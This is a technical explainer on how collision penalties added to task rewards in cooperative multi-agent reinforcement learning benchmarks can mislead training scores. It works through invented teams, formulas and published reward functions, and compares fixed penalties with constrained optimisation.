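# Safety penalties in cooperative multi-agent benchmarks: how they distort the task signal and make training scores misleading

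## Background: teams of learning agents, shared rewards and safety constraints

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. The agents may be robots crossing a room, or separate controllers that each move a few joints of one robot. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are simulated tasks with fixed scoring rules. Many of these tasks also have safety requirements, such as that robots reach their targets without hitting each other. Benchmark designers often subtract a penalty for each collision from the task reward. The combined reward then depends on both how well and how safely the team worked, and a change in it can come from either.

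### From one agent to a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step the environment has a state, such as the positions and velocities of all the bodies in a simulation. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward, which is the learning algorithm's only information about what the designer wanted. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, often after a fixed number of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

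In the cooperative case, N agents act in parallel and the team receives a single joint reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls each agent's rule for choosing actions a local policy and the set of these rules the joint policy. A local policy can use only local observations, such as the relative positions of nearby teammates, and it often needs a memory of past observations because a single one can omit relevant information. This partial view makes the problem much harder: an algorithm can find the best policy for a single agent that sees the full state in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but doing so for a team with local views takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

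Most methods reduce the difficulty by training centrally and executing locally. During training, in a simulator, the algorithm may use information that no agent will have later, such as the full state or the actions of everyone else. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave each agent a "critic" during training, a network that estimates the return from the whole team's observations and actions. They did this because teammates keep learning, which makes the environment seem to change from any one agent's position. Including the teammates' actions in the critic's input removes this apparent change. Central information does not change the reward itself, however. If two agents in a team of five collide and the shared reward drops by 1, the other three receive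 the same drop.

### Shaping the reward and charging for accidents

Designers usually add terms to the reward to guide an agent toward its goal, a practice called reward shaping. Without them, a robot rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it earns anything. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the shaped reward as r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the added term, and warns that F can change which policy is best. In its example, a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

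One family of shaping terms avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ let

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode these terms cancel in pairs, because the agent gains an amount on entering a state and loses the same amount on leaving it. The total changes only by a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Collision penalties are not potential-based shaping rewards, and they should not be. Suppose a penalty were built from a potential, with Φ = −1 in every state where two agents overlap and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The team would receive −γ on entering a collision and +1 on leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, that +1 is worth γ, so the two rewards would cancel and the penalty would give the team no reason to avoid the crash. An ordinary collision penalty reduces the team's reward without a later reward to offset it.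 It is meant to change which policy is best, and how far it does so depends on its size.

The safety penalty is also zero most of the time. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward in many standard environments as two independent parts: a task term, such as the distance to a target, and a safety penalty that applies only at events such as collisions or coming too close. An activated safety penalty, in this sense, is one that stays at zero until such an event occurs. Agents can therefore learn from the task term at every step, but from the penalty only after something has gone wrong.

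### Constraints with a budget

The alternative is to keep safety out of the reward and treat it as a condition that the team must meet. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, set this up as a constrained Markov game. The game has the usual parts: a set of agents, states, joint actions, rules for how states change, and one reward R that all agents share. To these it adds safety costs. Each agent i has one or more cost functions Cᵢⱼ, numbers that the environment issues separately from the reward, and each cost has its own limit, the budget dᵢⱼ. The team looks for the joint policy π that maximises the expected return

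J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢⱼ(sₜ, aᵢₜ) ] ≤ dᵢⱼ for every agent i and every cost j,

where aₜ is the joint action at step t and aᵢₜ is agent i's part of it. A joint policy that satisfies all the inequalities is feasible. An infeasible policy is no solution, however high its return, and this is the main difference from a penalty, which a team can always outweigh by earning enough elsewhere.

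In this definition, an agent's cost at each step depends only on the state and its own action. Teammates still affect its later costs because their actions help produce the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. It may not put pedestrians at risk from other cars at that moment, but the traffic it causes can create hazards soon afterwards. In their other example, two cars enter an unprotected junction unaware of each other. Each decision looks safe locally, but together they cause a crash, so agents with separate costs still can't treat safety as something each handles alone.

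Some newer work uses a simpler version, with one cost for the whole team. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) enforces a budget on that cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a non-negative cost for which all agents share responsibility, with one budget per episode. A team cost is easier to write down and measure, but by itself it does not show which agent caused it.

All of these budgets limit an average, so teams with different patterns of unsafe behavior can meet the same budget. In one set of experiments, Gu and colleagues set the limit at 10 in a simulation where an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, a team that spends 10 steps of every episode in the unsafe zone meets that budget exactly. So does a team that stays out of the zone in nine episodes of every ten and spends 100 steps there in the tenth.

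Discounting also means that the constraint, as formally written, gives little weight to accidents late in a long episode. The same experiments use γ = 0.99, so an unsafe step at t = 500 has a weight of about 0.007 in the discounted sum.

Wang and colleagues set a stricter constraint. They define a function of the state, c(x), that is zero or negative when the state is safe, and require c(x) ≤ 0 at every moment, so a single unsafe moment disqualifies a trajectory. The two formulations agree when the average-cost budget is zero, because safety costs in that formulation are never negative and can average zero only if practically every episode has none. Any budget above zero allows some violations. That may be reasonable for harm that builds up gradually, such as wear on a joint, but it is an odd way to specify that two vehicles should not crash.

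### The two test beds

Much of the evidence on safety penalties comes from two families of simulated tasks. The older is the multi-agent particle environment, which Lowe and colleagues used for their experiments. Its agents are discs that move around a flat plane containing landmarks. In the cooperative navigation task (or "Spread"), the team has to cover all the landmarks, but no agent is assigned a particular one. The environment rewards the team for having an agent close to each landmark and penalises agents that collide.

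A common set-up, which *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes in detail, has three agents, three landmarks and episodes of 25 steps. At each step, every agent receives the same reward: minus the sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent, with a further −1 for a collision. One collision therefore lowers the reward as much as leaving one landmark one unit further from its nearest agent for one step. The paper also defines two test variants that raise the collision penalty to 5 and 50 but leave the physical environment unchanged. At 50, one collision lowers the episode's total reward as much as two extra units of distance on every step.

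Covering the landmarks conflicts with avoiding collisions, since agents that converge on the landmarks also converge on one another. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes this trade-off and notes that the task gets harder with more agents.

Wang and colleagues built a safe version with six tasks, each with two or three agents. In one task, three agents pass between large corridor walls to reach targets on the far side. In others, the agents go around obstacles and then form a line or a triangle. In most tasks, each agent has its own target and its reward depends on its distance from that target, while overlapping an obstacle brings a penalty of 10. Their simulator also lets the time between decisions vary, whereas the original uses fixed steps of 0.1.

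Gu and colleagues introduced Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which is named after MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The agents usually share a single robot. Each controls some of its joints, and together they have to make it run. The task names indicate how the joints are divided. In "3x2" HalfCheetah, three agents each control two of a running robot's six joints, and in "4x2" Ant, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark suite, splits robots among agents in the same way.

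The safety cost in these tasks is either 0 or 1 at each step. For the Ant robots, it is 1 when the robot comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over, which the simulator detects from the height of the torso. For HalfCheetah, it is 1 when the robot is less than 9 metres from an obstacle that moves along the corridor with it. Wang and colleagues kept both distances in their adaptation, with walls as the obstacles. Because closeness alone incurs the cost, a robot can accumulate a large total without touching anything. In a corridor 9 metres wide, one of Gu and colleagues' layouts, the 1.8-metre margins leave a safe strip 5.4 metres wide.

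In Gu and colleagues' Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the safety cost depends only on the position of the robot's torso, so all the agents in one robot face the same cost, even though a constrained Markov game allows each agent its own. The environment reports this cost separately from the reward, whereas cooperative navigation includes the penalty in the reward. Anyone who wants a single score from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo therefore has to decide how much an unsafe step should weigh against forward speed.

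### Notation, and two meanings of "cost"

From here on, l is the task cost, the negative of the task reward. It is the distance from the targets in the particle tasks and negative forward speed in the running tasks. The penalty k is the safety penalty that the environment gives at a step, before any reweighting. The penalty weight β multiplies k in the combined cost l + βk, and the budget d is the maximum average safety cost that a constrained problem allows. If an environment fixes the size of the penalty, as with the 1 or the 10 for a collision, that size is part of k, and β is 1.

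The papers themselves agree on very little of this, and the letter c is a particular trap.

| Work | Task side | Safety side | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | reward R | cost C | budget c |
| Ji and colleagues | reward R | cost C | budget b |
| Patel and Truong | reward r | cost c | budget d |
| *SafeDiSTL* | reward r | cost c | budget d |
| Wang and colleagues | cost l | penalty κ, constraint function c(x) | c(x) ≤ 0 at every moment |

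The word "cost" also has several meanings. In the learning curves of Gu and colleagues, it means safety cost, so a low curve means a safe team. Wang and colleagues plot "cost" against constraint violations, so there it means task cost, and a team with a low cost may still be having collisions. They also use the word for the collision penalty, and for the sum of task cost and penalty over a whole episode.

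## How task cost and penalty are added into one training score

In an appendix to their February 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues explain how they turn the environment's signals into the learning curves in their figures. At each step t, they add the task cost l and the penalty k to get a combined cost for the step,

ψₜ = lₜ + kₜ,

add up the steps of the episode,

J = Σₜ ψₜ,

and change the sign, so that higher is better:

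S = −J.

S is the training score. The formula has no separate weight (β is 1), so the size of the penalty alone determines how much safety counts relative to the task.

An episode in their particle tasks lasts 50 steps, so three agents that each stay 0.2 units from their targets have a combined task cost of 0.6 per step and 30 per episode. A single step of overlap adds a penalty of 10, whether the agents graze each other or overlap deeply, and raises the total to 40. The paper doesn't specify an important detail: whether a collision between two agents adds 10 to the team's total, or 20 because the penalty is counted once for each agent.

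Wang and colleagues defend the sum by saying it "directly reflects performance under both objectives", and they cite Gu and colleagues as a precedent. The precedent is loose, because Gu and colleagues' environment reports the safety cost separately from the reward. Besides the score, Wang and colleagues report a violation rate, the share of 100 evaluation episodes in which any penalty occurs.

### Two teams, one number each

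Either objective can change the sum, but the sum does not show how much each contributed, so it can put two teams in the wrong order. In an invented example with the values above, the team receives a penalty of 10 for each step of overlap.

Team A takes the direct route and has a task cost of 30 per episode. In 20% of episodes, two of its agents collide and overlap for two steps, which adds a penalty of 20. The average penalty per episode is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the team scores −34. Team B takes a detour and never has a collision. Its task cost is 36, so it scores −36. A researcher who goes by the score will pick Team A despite its collisions.

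How unsafe could Team A become before it lost its lead? If it has a collision in a share p of episodes, its average score is −(30 + 20p). It beats Team B as long as

30 + 20p < 36, or p < 0.3.

With these numbers, Team A wins at any violation rate below 30%. More generally, the less safe team wins when

p < Δl / (m × k),

where Δl is the extra task cost of the safe team, m is the number of overlap steps in an episode with a collision, and k is the penalty for each of those steps.

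Team A gets this much room from a small difference in task cost. Six points over 50 steps is 0.12 units of distance per step for the whole team, or 0.04 per agent. Agents in the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the maintained code for cooperative navigation, have a radius of 0.15, so Team B's agents are on average about a quarter of a radius further from their targets.

### What a rising curve leaves open

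The same problem affects a single team over time. Suppose a team starts with a task cost of 60 and a penalty of 20, and its score later rises from −80 to −60. Several different changes could produce this rise. The team may have cut its task cost to 40 while colliding as much as before, or it may have stopped colliding but made no progress on the task. It may also have halved its task cost to 30 while its penalty rose to 30, in which case collisions increased by half even though the score improved.

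Wang and colleagues test the three parts of their training loss with ablations, which remove one component of a method to see what it contributes. They measure the effect by cumulative reward, and report that removing either of two parts makes it much worse. From this combined score alone, a reader can't tell whether the weakened versions crash more or just end up further from their targets. In a related test, where they change the relative weights of the three parts, they report the distance to the target separately, which makes the result easier to interpret.

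Averaging over episodes also makes rare accidents hard to see. If Team A reduced its collisions to one episode in a hundred, those collisions would lower its average score by only 0.2. Task cost also varies between episodes because starting positions differ. If its standard deviation is 5, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.5, more than twice the effect of the collisions. Very different accidents can also have the same effect on the average. Two steps of overlap in 20% of episodes lower the score by 4 points, and so do 50 steps of overlap in 0.8% of episodes.

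A training score can change even when the team's behavior stays the same. The newer version of the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* has an optional curriculum in which agents first learn to cover the landmarks without a collision penalty, then continue training with the penalty restored. When the penalty returns, a team that collides as often as before scores lower.

This information is easy to keep because the environment computes the two parts separately before adding them. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, plots reward and cost separately even for methods trained on their sum. Researchers still need to check what they log. The older Farama Foundation code includes a diagnostic function that returns collisions and distances as separate numbers, but it compares each agent with every agent in the team,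 including itself, so three agents that never touch would register 75 collisions in a 25-step episode. The reward function in the same file leaves out the self-comparison.

### The implied price of a collision

Team A's 30% margin depends on how much task cost lowers the score by as much as one collision, which papers rarely state. In a 50-step particle task, one step of overlap lowers the score as much as 0.2 units of extra distance, summed over the team, at every step. Several other design choices change this equivalence even if the collision penalty stays at 10. The table shows their effects for the two invented teams, assuming Team B's detour always adds 0.04 units of distance per agent per step.

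| Set-up | Team B's extra task cost | Penalty in an episode with a collision | Team A wins below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, 50 steps, team pays 10 per overlap step | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Each colliding agent pays 10 | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Episode of 100 steps | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Six agents, one colliding pair | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Control interval halved, penalty for every overlap step | 12 | 40 | 30% |
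| Control interval halved, one charge of 20 per collision | 12 | 20 | 60% |

Wang and colleagues do not specify whether each agent in a collision is penalized separately. If each one is, Team A's score drops from −34 to −38 and Team B takes the lead, although neither team has changed its behavior.

In a longer episode, a collision makes up a smaller share of the total penalty because the distance term accumulates at every step, while the collision happens once. In the newer Farama code, an optional setting ends the episode as soon as the agents have covered every landmark. Finishing sooner then raises the score by avoiding further distance penalties, so pushing past a teammate can also raise the score if that saves enough steps.

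Halving the control interval, the time between decisions, doubles the number of steps in the same stretch of simulated time, so the distance term counts twice as often. A long overlap also counts twice as often, so its weight relative to the distance term stays the same. But a one-off penalty loses half its relative weight, as does a contact so brief that it registers at only one step. Wang and colleagues let the interval vary within an episode, and their score adds up the steps without weighting them by duration. An overlap during a run of short steps can therefore add a larger penalty than an equally long overlap within one long step.

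Their running robots trade speed against safety at a different rate. The reward at each step is forward speed, the distance covered divided by the step length, and each unsafe step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty is subtracted from the reward without scaling, an unsafe step cancels one metre per second of speed for that step, whatever the step length. A robot that ran at 3 metres per second and spent the whole episode in the unsafe zone would score 2 per step, beating a robot that kept its distance from the walls and ran at 1.9. If the designers had instead rewarded the distance covered in each step, halving the step length would have doubled the penalty for each unsafe second.

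The weight of the collision penalty relative to the distance term also depends on team size. In the Farama version of the standard cooperative navigation code, each agent's reward is by default half local and half global. The local part is −1 for each teammate the agent overlaps. The global part is the landmark distance term, which is the same for every agent. When two agents overlap for a step, each loses 0.5, so the team's total falls by 1. When one landmark is one unit further from its nearest agent, all N agents lose 0.5, so the total falls by N/2. One step of overlap therefore lowers the team's total as much as 2/N units of distance, which is 0.67 units for three agents and 0.2 for ten.

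OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), the original code, produces the same ratio in another way. Each agent's reward contains the distance term and its own collision penalties, and in cooperative tasks the environment adds up all the rewards and gives every agent the total. The total therefore counts distance N times and a collision between two agents twice. OpenRL, a separate library, uses the same rule. In the simpler set-up described earlier, which counts each term once, a collision counts as much as one unit of distance. All of these versions could accurately report "a collision penalty of 1".

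Some designers scale the penalty explicitly. *One for All, All for One* (2026), which plans paths for several agents in a maze, averages the collision penalty over all pairs of agents. A team of three has 3 pairs and a team of ten has 45, so the same crash between two agents counts one fifteenth as much in the larger team. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps collisions in a separate cost, divides that cost by the length of the episode, and counts each contact twice, once for each agent. One step of contact therefore adds 0.04 to the team's total cost in a 50-step episode and 0.02 in a 100-step one.

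The effect of a collision on the score also depends on whether it ends the episode. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both options. When a pursuing drone hits its target with its body instead of catching it in the net, both drones receive a soft penalty and the episode continues. When two pursuers collide, the episode ends with a heavy penalty, because soft penalties had slowed the learning of tactics for spreading out. Ending the episode removes the rewards and costs of the remaining steps, so a crash hurts the score more if those steps would have added rewards and less if they would have added costs. Suppose a team loses 0.6 points per step for distance and crashes at step 10 of 50. It avoids 24 points of task cost, which is more than the 10-point penalty for the crash.

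An incentive of this kind may explain why the baseline policy in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) collapsed to a 100% collision rate in preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode. In the task, a single robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars, and its reward includes a penalty for distance and a small penalty for time at every step. The final version lets the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one and 0.05 for each step of time. The penalty for one step inside a pillar therefore equals the time penalty for four steps.

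### How many crashes a published reward function tolerates

The reward function sets the trade-off between task cost and penalty, so anyone can work it out before training starts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* for published reward functions used to train self-driving cars. They studied single vehicles, but the method also works for teams.

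They compare three drives. In one, the car reaches its destination. In another, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the third, it stays parked. Let G be the total reward for a drive, and let p be the share of drives that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

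Solving for p gives the crash rate above which a car would score higher if it stayed parked.

One of the functions, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, charges 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate totals of 0.8 for a success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. This gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835,

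or about five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the function accepts one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

That was one of the two better results. The other seven of the nine functions that allowed the calculation gave a higher total to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Under the strictest of the nine, driving scored at least as well as staying parked even with one collision every 1.02 kilometres. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

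The size of the penalty was a poor guide to how many collisions a function allowed. The strictest function subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at speed v, or more than 2,300 at the average speed in that task. Driving can still score as well as parking at an average of one crash per kilometre, because a parked car loses 120 points by the time limit, while a successful trip loses only about 31. Another function, from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, adds the car's speed in metres per second to its score every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision. At 5 metres per second, the car regains those 10 points in about 0.2 seconds. If the function added the speed every 0.4 seconds instead, this would take about 0.8 seconds.

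Knox and colleagues had to estimate some of the inputs, such as assuming a one-kilometre route where a paper gave too little information. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, for which real-world safety standards are irrelevant. The figures for human drivers are also rough. But errors in these inputs would have to be enormous to eliminate a 2,000-fold gap.

In Wang and colleagues' particle tasks, three agents that start one unit from their targets and never move have a task cost of 3 per step, or 150 per episode, so they score −150. A team that halves the task cost to 75 but overlaps for seven steps in every episode, at a penalty of 10 per step, scores −145. The team that collides in every episode therefore gets a better training score than the team that never moves.

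One argument for lenient penalties is that a beginner crashes often, and if each crash carries a large penalty, its best option at first may be to stay still. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they treat it as a training problem. They suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, so that the agent has leniency while it learns but the result is still judged at the true weight.

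### The case for a single score

If a team trains on the combined reward, the algorithm optimises the combined score, so plotting that score shows whether learning works. Knox and colleagues looked at eight driving papers that had added shaping terms to the reward, and found that only three reported the return. Where a paper gives only other measures, such as a collision rate, a reader can't tell whether the car crashes because the algorithm optimised badly or because the reward function favours crashing.

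This argument is weaker for Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their method learns separate estimates of task cost and constraint violation, and they compare it with methods that also handle the constraint separately in training. They use the fixed sum as a score to evaluate the methods afterwards. This score also treats time differently from the training objective, which discounts later steps with γ = 0.99. A collision at the last of 50 steps has a weight of about 0.61 in a discounted return and 1 in the score.

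A single number also ranks all methods. With two numbers, a fast team that sometimes crashes can't be ranked against a slow team that never does until someone decides how much speed a crash is worth. A penalty sets that trade-off in advance and in public, which is better than leaving each reader to estimate it. But authors must state the penalty in terms readers can judge, such as metres of detour or seconds of delay per collision.

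The best justification for adding task cost and penalty is that the penalty equals the actual cost of the harm. Knox and colleagues distinguish between terms that measure outcomes people care about and terms that only steer the agent toward good behavior. Trading one such outcome against another can improve the overall result, and it should if the weights are right. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring all outcomes in money, and point out that governments already do this for some of the hardest cases. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If repairing two warehouse robots after a collision costs as much as a known amount of delay, the sum is the right measure, and Team A may really be the better team.

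It is hard to say how large a benchmark's collision penalty should be, because simulated discs suffer no damage when they overlap, and a penalty of 10 does not correspond to any particular harm. Adding the penalty to the task cost may also be the wrong approach. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task that succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without a collision, so speed cannot make up for a crash. Wang and colleagues' formal problem is similar, since it requires the constraint to hold at every moment. Under that definition, a fifth of Team A's episodes are failures regardless of their task cost, yet Team A still has the best training score.

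## When a fixed penalty can stand in for a constraint, and when it cannot

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the potential-based shaping terms described earlier, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), do not change which policy is best. Over an episode of T steps, they cancel except for the first and last potentials:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

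The team cannot influence Φ(s₀). The other term vanishes in an endless task if Φ is bounded, and in a finite one if the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state. Otherwise, the team could gain by finishing in a state with high potential, since the discount can leave much of that term intact. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps, for example, γᵀ is still about 0.61.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

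Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the proofs to several agents. They showed that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. Because of the same cancellation, agent i's shaping terms add up to −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever it and its teammates do, so shaping does not change how much the agent gains by switching policies. But a team can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and shaping can still affect which one it learns. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can significantly improve the final joint policy.

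A collision penalty does not cancel in this way, so it can change which policy is best. Whether the new best policy also solves the constrained problem depends on the budget and the weight.

### A budget of zero

Let L(π) be the expected task cost of a joint policy π over an episode, and K(π) its expected safety penalty before weighting. The penalised problem is to minimise

L(π) + βK(π),

and the constrained problem is to minimise L(π) subject to K(π) ≤ d.

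Suppose that d is zero and that the team has at least one policy that never breaks the constraint. Let π₀ be the best such policy, with task cost L₀. A policy π that sometimes breaks the constraint beats π₀ in the penalised problem if

L(π) + βK(π) < L₀, or β < (L₀ − L(π)) / K(π).

The fraction is the amount by which π reduces task cost per unit of penalty. Let β* be its highest value over all violating policies. If the weight is below β*, some violating policy beats π₀, and above β*, none does.

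Suppose a policy never breaks the constraint but keeps further from obstacles than it needs to, so its task cost L₁ is higher than L₀. Neither this policy nor π₀ incurs a penalty, so their totals are L₁ and L₀ at every weight β, and no weight makes the needlessly cautious policy better than π₀.

The two invented teams from earlier illustrate this. Team A had a task cost of 30 and an average penalty of 4, and Team B had a task cost of 36 and no collisions. Suppose that the lowest task cost a team can achieve with an average penalty of K is

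L(K) = 36 − 2K + K²/8, for K between 0 and 8.

Both teams lie on this curve. The penalised optimum is where one more unit of penalty would save exactly β units of task cost, so 2 − K/4 = β, or K = 8 − 4β. K reaches zero at β = 2.

| Weight β | Average penalty at the optimum | Task cost at the optimum | If the budget is 0 | If the budget is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 28 | violates | violates |
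| 1 | 4 | 30 | violates | violates |
| 1.5 | 2 | 32.5 | violates | correct |
| 2 | 0 | 36 | correct | overcautious |
| 20 | 0 | 36 | correct | overcautious |

At β = 1, Team A is the best possible team. Teams A and B tie at β = 1.5, with a total of 36 each, but a team with an average penalty of 2 does better than both, with a lower total of 35.5. Safety becomes optimal only at β = 2, when the penalty for each step of overlap is 20 instead of 10.

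The threshold β* is finite if episodes have a fixed length and the agents have finitely many possible observations and actions. The team then has finitely many deterministic policies, and if its agents remember their observations, randomising cannot beat the best of these on a weighted sum. In continuous control, β* may be infinite. For example, if accepting a small average penalty K raised task return by 2√K, the gain per unit of penalty would be 2/√K, which grows without limit as K shrinks. The optimum at weight β would then be K = 1/β², so every finite weight would leave some violations.

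### Why a heavily penalised team may freeze

Teams trained with a heavy penalty sometimes stop attempting the task. If the budget is zero and a good violation-free policy exists, this cannot be because the penalty shifted the optimum.

One possible reason is the learning process. Suppose a half-trained team has a task cost of 60 and an average penalty of 8, while standing still has a task cost of 150 and no penalty. Standing still scores better than this team's policy when 60 + 8β > 150, which means any penalty weight β above 11.25. At β = 20, the half-trained team scores −220, standing still scores −150, and Team B's policy would score −36. An algorithm that improves its policy in small steps may settle on standing still and never find Team B's policy.

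Randomness can have a similar effect. If noise in the motors makes every moving team collide occasionally, no moving policy is violation-free, and standing still may be the right solution to the constrained problem too. Suppose a team has a task cost of 30 and a two-step collision in one episode out of 200, for an average penalty of 0.1. It scores worse than standing still only at weights above 1,200. Many algorithms also add randomness to the actions during training so that the agents explore, which can make a policy look dangerous when it would be safe without the noise.

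Limited observation is another possible cause. Agents that cannot see around a corner may have to slow down at every corner to be certain of avoiding a crash. This may be the best violation-free policy for agents with only local views, even though it may seem timid to an observer who can see the whole map.

These explanations call for different remedies. If a researcher lowers the penalty weight below β* to get a frozen team moving, the team may start moving because collisions have become worthwhile.

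### A budget above zero

With a positive budget, a heavy penalty makes the optimum overcautious. Suppose the budget is 2, which allows a two-step collision in 10% of episodes. In the table, the only correct weight is 1.5. At 2 or above, the best penalised team never collides, and its task cost is 3.5 points higher than necessary. The correct weight is the slope of the trade-off curve at the budget, and a designer rarely knows that slope before solving the problem.

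Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, make the difficulty of choosing a weight one of their main objections to fixed penalties. A weight sets only the rate at which the penalised quantity is traded against the task objective, so finding one that produces the required level takes trial and error. In one experiment, they trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its connections active. They needed seven full training runs to find a weight that left 50.5% active, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. The experiment gives little support to their claim that going further than the limit requires hurts performance: training accuracy was 99.97% with 25% of the connections active and 99.99% with 50.5%.

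In their other experiment, using a fixed penalty reduced accuracy. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average at about 54% or lower. The next, 2.15, raised it to 75% but reduced accuracy to 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84%, for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. Its weight settled at 1.83, between 1 and 2.15, which were neighbouring values in the search. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a fixed weight that works, so the experiment shows only that such a weight is hard to find.

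Neither experiment involves agents, but a team with a positive budget faces the same difficulty. The paper's argument about accountability also applies to such teams. Anyone can see that raising a collision budget from 2% to 5% of episodes weakens the requirement, but lowering a penalty weight from 1.5 to 1.2 may look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for preferences, where some trade-off is acceptable, and object to them only for non-negotiable requirements.

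### Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

Ramirez and colleagues describe a one-variable problem for which no fixed weight gives the right answer. The task cost is cos x, the penalty is sin x, and x lies between 0 and π/2. The aim is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls as x rises, the solution is the largest permitted x, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this is π/6, with a task cost of about 0.87.

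A fixed weight c turns the problem into minimising cos x + c sin x. This function is concave over the range, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the penalty is 1, far over the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the penalty is zero but the task cost is 1. At c = 1 the two ends tie. This is Proposition 3 of the paper, and it means no fixed weight gives π/6. Even the problem's true Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58 here, leads to π/2 when used as a fixed weight.

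With a limit of zero, however, the solution is x = 0, and every weight above 1 finds it.

A team might face a similar trade-off if it can reach its targets either through a narrow gap or by a longer route, with no useful compromise between the two. It can still compromise on average by choosing between the routes at random, for example by using the gap in half of its episodes. Its average penalty and average task cost are then halfway between those of the two routes.

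Randomising in this way is the reason why problems with a single agent behave better. For a given weight β, consider the lowest value over all policies of

L(π) + β(K(π) − d).

This value is never above the lowest task cost among policies that meet the budget, because the penalty term for those policies is zero or negative. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest task cost and the highest lower bound that any weight gives. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for a single agent with a general class of policies, even though the problem is not convex.

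If the gap is zero, some weight gives the right value, but optimising with that weight may not produce the right policy. Suppose that only the policies of Teams A and B exist and the budget is 2. The best solution uses Team A's policy in half of the episodes and Team B's in the other half, for a task cost of 33. At β = 1.5, both policies and every mixture of them have the same penalised total, 36, so an algorithm could return any of them, including Team A's policy, which exceeds the budget. Team A's policy is the unique optimum at β = 1.49, and Team B's is the unique optimum at β = 1.51.

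*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one agent and three locations. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer locations, and as much of the rest as possible in the middle one. It has to move from the middle to one of the outer locations, where it can stay or return. The agent solves this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, which gives each location a third of the time.

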